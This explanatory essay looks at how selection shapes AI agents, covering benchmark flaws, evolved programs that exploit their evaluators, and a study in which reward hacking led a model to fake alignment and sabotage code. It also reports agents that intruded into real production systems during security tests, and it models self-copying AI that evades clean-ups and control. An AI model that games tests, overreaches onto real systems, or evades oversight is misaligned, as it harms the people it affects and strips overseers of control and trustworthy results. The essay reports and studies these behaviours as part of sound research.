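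If those 82 problems were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. But a model can solve some of them by remembering the original fix, which is public. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce fixes or details of problem descriptions from memory. Near the top of the scale, the benchmark therefore favours models that have seen the answers, even over better programmers. This matters less for an agent at 50 per cent, such as the best one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because differences in score at that level are probably mostly due to skill.

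OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also faulty. Human reviewers judged that the tests for 9.4 per cent of the tasks covered too little, which let incomplete solutions pass.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

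Project maintainers may reject even a correct program. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR, which evaluates AI systems, adjusted the figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. The result is therefore better evidence about the tests than about what the agents could have achieved.

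*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the company Cognition that judges an agent's code by whether a project's maintainer would merge it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent gets a real project and one problem to fix. Its solution must pass tests the agent hasn't seen and meet a rubric, written by a maintainer, that covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's conventions. FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, keeps the maintainer's merge decision as the standard. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, 49.1 per cent.

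Writing a rubric takes more of an expert's time than reusing existing tests, but a rubric can include requirements that tests miss, such as readable code. It is still a proxy if evolution selects on it, because a program could meet every listed requirement and still annoy the maintainer in some other way.

### How often programs exploit their evaluators

Recent studies have mostly counted tests that an agent could exploit, which is easier than measuring how often evolution finds the exploit. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit in which AI agents tried to cheat on 1,968 tasks and succeeded on 323, or 16 per cent. If a designer chose ten of these tasks at random, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one was exploitable. But the harm may be small in some cases. The same paper mentions a preregistered experiment on whether leaky tests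 damage training, which found a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems.

Checking environments before a run doesn't find every flaw. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training groups of AI agents by reinforcement learning. Its developers audited the training environments in advance, but still made 305 fixes to 114 collections of environment code during the run. Some environments leaked the answer, for instance by leaving the human solution in the project's version history. Others were missing problem descriptions or programs, so not all 305 fixes closed loopholes.

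*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes evolved programs that exploited a gap in their evaluator. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has read, and the researchers were evolving rules for which results to keep when memory is short. Two evolved programs kept everything. The evaluator didn't check how many results a program kept, so it compared a model using full memory with others limited to less. The researchers added the check and corrected the programs. In another run, an evolved program contained the same kind of change in a part of the code that was meant to stay fixed. The standard prompt had not told the language model writing the programs which parts were fixed.

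A single cheat can take over quickly. FunSearch keeps its programs in separate subpopulations, or islands. It periodically clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. Suppose one of eight islands contains a cheat with the highest score. If each restart copies from a surviving island chosen at random, the cheat will occupy two islands on average after the first reset. If it keeps doubling, it will occupy all eight after the third.

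*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) tries to stop this with a second AI agent, which reads the code of every candidate that passes the tests and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. Checking every passing candidate is better than checking only the final winner, because it removes cheats before they have descendants. But the second agent's mistakes become new loopholes. The audit paper cites one AI judge that was only 55.4 per cent accurate at recognising malicious changes to software.

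### What models learn from exploiting tests

An AI model that learns to exploit tests may also change in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training, using reinforcement learning, as with the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues studied. One trick was to end a program early with a code that signals success, which made the test software record a pass.

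The model learned to cheat and also began to do things that no test had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage software projects, including the code for the study itself. Ordinary safety training in conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Three remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third, the model still cheated, but the bad behaviour no longer spread to other situations. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to be the kind of agent that breaks rules, while cheating with permission doesn't. The researchers had supplied the tricks in advance and chosen tasks with weak tests, so the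 experiment shows that bad behaviour can spread this way, but not how often it does.

Tests can also fail to keep an agent's actions inside the artificial environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its models acted on real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models saw evidence that the systems were real, discounted it and continued the task. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt to hide it. A score for completing the task gives an agent no reason to stop when the systems turn out to be real, unless the designer also rewards stopping.

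## When selection continues after release

Suppose the warehouse robot passes every check, and its maker leases several slightly different versions of it to 500 warehouses. The maker bred the robots to keep a safe distance from people, but one version saves a few seconds on every trip by cutting past workers. If managers renew leases based only on boxes moved per hour, this more dangerous version spreads without anyone intending it to.

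After release, the selection criterion depends on who decides which copies to keep. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give two everyday examples: a customer gives the next job to the agent that completed the last one, and a platform cuts off an agent that breaks a rule. The customer selects for finishing tasks and the platform for good conduct. Sometimes an agent can't satisfy both, as when it is asked for a confidential document and must either send it or withhold it.

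### Task generations and conduct generations

Brennan and colleagues model a lineage, a population of copies that share a policy. Conditions reward the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 per cent. As in the two-action model from *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, every copy in a generation faces the same conditions, and only copies that took the rewarded action leave offspring. In this model, each of those copies leaves *m* offspring.

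A single copy does best by always doing the task, since it then succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But a lineage in which every copy does this dies out in the first conduct generation, which on average is the fifth. If a share *f* of the copies do the task, the lineage grows by a factor of *mf* in a task generation and *m*(1 − *f*) in a conduct generation. Its long-run growth rate, on a logarithmic scale, is

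0.8 ln(*mf*) + 0.2 ln(*m*(1 − *f*))

As in the earlier model, growth is fastest when the share matches the odds, here at *f* = 0.8. The table uses the formula with *m* = 2.

| Copies that do the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Long-run growth factor per generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.16 |
| 99% | 79% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | Dies out |

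The 68 per cent is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2. But the winning mixture behaves badly in a conduct generation, when 80 per cent of its copies do the task. In this model, selection produces copies that always follow a rule only in situations where conditions never reward breaking it.

### Why a task-only test favours the first policy

If a test environment checks only whether the agent finished the task, every generation is a task generation. The 80/20 lineage loses a fifth of its copies in each one, and after ten generations it is only 11 per cent as large as a lineage that always does the task. A developer who releases the winner of this test therefore releases the task-only lineage, which has only an 11 per cent chance of surviving its first ten generations after release.

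Brennan and colleagues apply this model to an incident at OpenAI in 2026. About 1,200 agents had cybersecurity tasks in which the only measure of success was capturing a "flag" from a target program. The intended route to the flag was closed for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. About 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model fits this behaviour, but Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired it. Investigators also recorded agents that refused or held back.

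### How task-only training undoes learned conduct

A developer might instead let the agent learn from people when to do the task. In the model, the agent counts how often people have rewarded the task in each situation. It starts with two imaginary observations, one in which the task was rewarded and one in which it wasn't, so after *k* task rewards in *n* exposures it does the task with a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If people have rewarded the agent for withholding a certain document all 100 times, it sends the document with a probability of 1/102, or about 1 per cent.

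Now the developer trains the agent further in an environment that rewards only the task. After *j* more exposures, the probability is (1 + *j*)/(102 + *j*), which reaches one half after 100 exposures. The first violation usually comes much sooner, because the small probabilities add up. The table applies when somebody checks one copy at each exposure.

| Earlier exposures that rewarded good conduct | Task-only exposures until half the copies break the rule | Task-only exposures until a first violation is more likely than not |
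| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

With 100 copies under observation, the 37 in the last row drops to about 4. An agent that forgets is even less stable. If each new exposure moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards what the latest conditions rewarded, seven task-only exposures reverse that behaviour, however long the agent spent among people.

Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks trained to predict which action people would reward. After about 139 human exposures to each situation, they switched the networks to task-only training. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the strict rules with probability 0.12 after 21 task-only exposures per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest observation exceeded 0.97 after 3.5 exposures. Mixing old examples of good conduct into later training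 may therefore offer protection with little extra effort, but Brennan and colleagues have proposed, not run, the matching experiment on a language model.

The developer could also prohibit the action outright, and no later training in the model can undo the prohibition. But if the developer is wrong and conditions reward the action in 5 per cent of cases, a lineage that always refuses dies out after 20 exposures on average.

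### What the all-or-nothing assumption contributes

Real customers and platforms rarely wipe out every copy that made the wrong choice. Brennan and colleagues also work out what happens if a copy that breaks a rule in a conduct generation keeps a fraction η of its normal offspring, while a copy that refuses a rewarded task still leaves none. The best share of copies doing the task becomes

min(0.8/(1 − η), 1)

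If violators keep a tenth of their offspring, the best share rises from 80 to 89 per cent. If they keep a fifth, it reaches 100 per cent, so a penalty that removes four-fifths of a violator's offspring is too weak to make selection favour any good conduct. Leniency towards refusal has the opposite effect. If violations remain fatal but a copy that refuses a rewarded task keeps half its offspring, selection favours always refusing whenever conditions reward the task in no more than half of generations.

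The result also depends on all copies facing the same conditions. If each copy serves its own customer and the customers judge independently, some copies succeed in every generation, so the lineage doesn't need to hedge and the best policy is always to do the task. The best share is 88 per cent when all copies face the same conditions in half of the generations, and 97 per cent when they do in a tenth.

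Ordinary markets probably resemble these softer versions more than the original model. Each customer judges independently, so a vendor whose agent breaks a rule usually loses only some of its business. A designer therefore can't assume the market will preserve good conduct just because people reward it a fifth of the time. A platform-wide rule that removes every offending copy at once comes closer to the original model.

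### Breeders, ecosystems and imperfect control

In the model so far, something outside the agents decides which copies multiply. In a 2026 *PNAS* paper on "evolvable AI", Müller, Steels and Szathmáry examine what happens as people lose that power. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve. People control reproduction in the paper's breeder scenarios but lose that control in its ecosystem scenarios, where the researchers expect cheating, parasitism and deception to emerge even among very simple programs, as they did in Tierra.

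The paper also argues that breeding AI differs from breeding animals because developers select for cognitive ability, which may also make AI systems better at deceiving people and evading control. When farmers bred cattle for traits such as milk yield, the cattle became no better at escaping.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for whatever enables escape from that control. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in this way.

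Suppose a clean-up removes 99 per cent of ordinary unauthorised copies but only half the copies of a rare variant that hides better, and the variant starts as one copy in a million. Each clean-up multiplies the ratio of variant to ordinary copies by 50, so the variant becomes the majority after four clean-ups. If each clean-up removed only 10 per cent of ordinary copies and 5 per cent of the variant's, the variant would take about 256 clean-ups to become the majority.

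The stricter clean-up selects for escape much faster, but it can also end the problem. If there are only a few thousand unauthorised copies, there may be no variant among them that can escape, and repeated clean-ups could remove them all before one arises. The danger is greatest when survivors can multiply and vary between clean-ups. According to the HUN-REN Centre, the paper argues that central human control of AI reproduction should be "absolute and complete".

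### Boudry's reply that AI is domesticated

In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry says he thinks this misdescribes present AI. He defines domestication as human control over reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, because designers, consumers and regulators decide which ones survive. Most of these people want friendly, obedient systems, so selection should produce the opposite of selfishness.

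Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by users and platforms who want different things is still domestication, just as it was when countless farmers with their own tastes bred medieval crops. Having many different breeders may even make it less likely that all AI systems evolve towards one dangerous type. If a company breeds AI to be addictive, the harm comes from the company's aims, as with cigarettes. Boudry also points out that people chose the benchmarks that determined which agents the Darwin Gödel Machine copied, and that chess programs have become far stronger than grandmasters without becoming harder to control.

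In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving anyone, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works. Boudry also responds to the objection that developers can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, saying that dog breeders judged dogs the same way for millennia.

Both sides think AI that reproduces without human supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Simon Friederich concede this in *The Selfish Machine*. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks some AI will probably go feral one day, but he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner.

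Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about who controls copying. They think control weakens where anyone can copy and modify a model, while Boudry thinks many breeders hold it. They also disagree about what those breeders reward. Boudry thinks it is mostly docility, but the *PNAS* paper, in a passage Boudry quotes, lists engagement, virality and evasion of filters as things platforms may select for.

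Boudry seems right that selection by many people is not blind. But this doesn't help the designer much, since the managers who renewed the corner-cutting robot were also selecting deliberately, as breeders do. The model of Brennan and colleagues shows that even when humans completely control copying, selection can favour rule-breaking if they reward only task performance. The chess comparison is also weak, because a chess program's moves can't change which programs get copied, while the actions of an agent that can write code and rent computers might.

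### Why people may stop rewarding helpful AI

If good conduct depends on what people reward, they have to keep rewarding it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine whether people would. In their model, each AI instance either serves people, which takes a fraction *c* of the resources it could use to multiply, or keeps everything for itself. In each AI generation, a failure hits all instances of a lineage with probability *p*, for example because they share infrastructure. People then restore an instance with probability *s* if it served them and 1 − *s* if it did not.

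A healthier human population benefits every AI lineage, including those that did nothing for it, so this general benefit can't favour helpfulness. What can favour it is the better chance of restoration, which works like insurance. With no other rewards from people, the share of helpful instances that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it exceeds one. Here *a* is the AI's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity to restore it. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.1, perfect human judgement and no self-repair give a share of 20 per cent. If people judge correctly 95 per cent of the time, it drops to 15 per cent. If the AI can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can, it is about 4 per cent. Once *a* reaches 0.2, selection favours no helpfulness, however well people judge.

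Judging AI systems also takes effort. Lo and Zhao compare people who make this effort with people who restore AI systems indiscriminately. If both groups benefit equally from helpful AI, the careful group shrinks because only its members spend effort on judging. As it shrinks, average judgement gets worse, AI systems gain less from helping, and the careful people's effort achieves less. With the numbers above and no self-repair, more than 71 per cent of people would have to judge perfectly before selection favoured any helpful AI.

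Carefulness can survive if enough people are careful at the start and they get enough extra benefit from it themselves. For example, a company that checks its AI suppliers might get better service. Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as an inherited trait, but human genes would change far more slowly than AI. Their argument seems more relevant to business practices, which can disappear within a few years if they cost more than they earn. Funding evaluation through taxes would remove the advantage of leaving it to others.

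A positive share of helpful AI may still be too small to keep the human population from declining. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations that began identically and differed only in when failures occurred, helpfulness rose enough in time to secure human growth. The AI in these simulations could restore itself. When it can't restore itself in the model, it can't drive the human population to zero, because a shrinking human population restores fewer AI systems.

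Lo and Zhao also give limited support to the warning about imperfect control. When people judge AI systems imperfectly, weak penalties leave selfish behaviour advantageous, while very strong ones make it worthwhile to fake good conduct or evade control. Only penalties between these extremes favour real compliance. If the controls later end and people stop favouring helpful systems, good conduct declines.

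### Observations that would favour each view

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Better evidence for an ecosystem would be copies that persist although nobody chose to run them, pass on differences to further copies, and become harder to remove after each clean-up. The evidence would favour Boudry's view if investigators could trace nearly every running copy to a person who wanted it, and later copies were no harder to remove than earlier ones.

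Rana and Singh want regulators to measure such things through an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model, not just the model. They argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to use in regulation without measurable thresholds.

Evidence about what people reward would have to come from usage. Boudry cites rising scores on alignment tests as a sign that competition favours good behaviour, but developers also use such tests to improve their models, so the scores are weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. A more informative test would compare model versions that do their tasks equally well but break rules at different rates in real use. Domestication is working if the rule-breakers lose customers, but if they gain customers, Brennan and colleagues' task-only environment describes the market better.

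Researchers could also test predictions from the two economic models. Brennan and colleagues predict that an agent with fixed weights for the task and the rule will break the rule more often as the task becomes more valuable. They predict no such increase for an agent that has learned how often people reward each action in situations it treats alike. Researchers could test this by raising only the task's value and counting violations. They could test Lo and Zhao's argument by recording whether companies that pay to check their AI systems get better service than those that don't, and whether the paying companies continue when their competitors stop.
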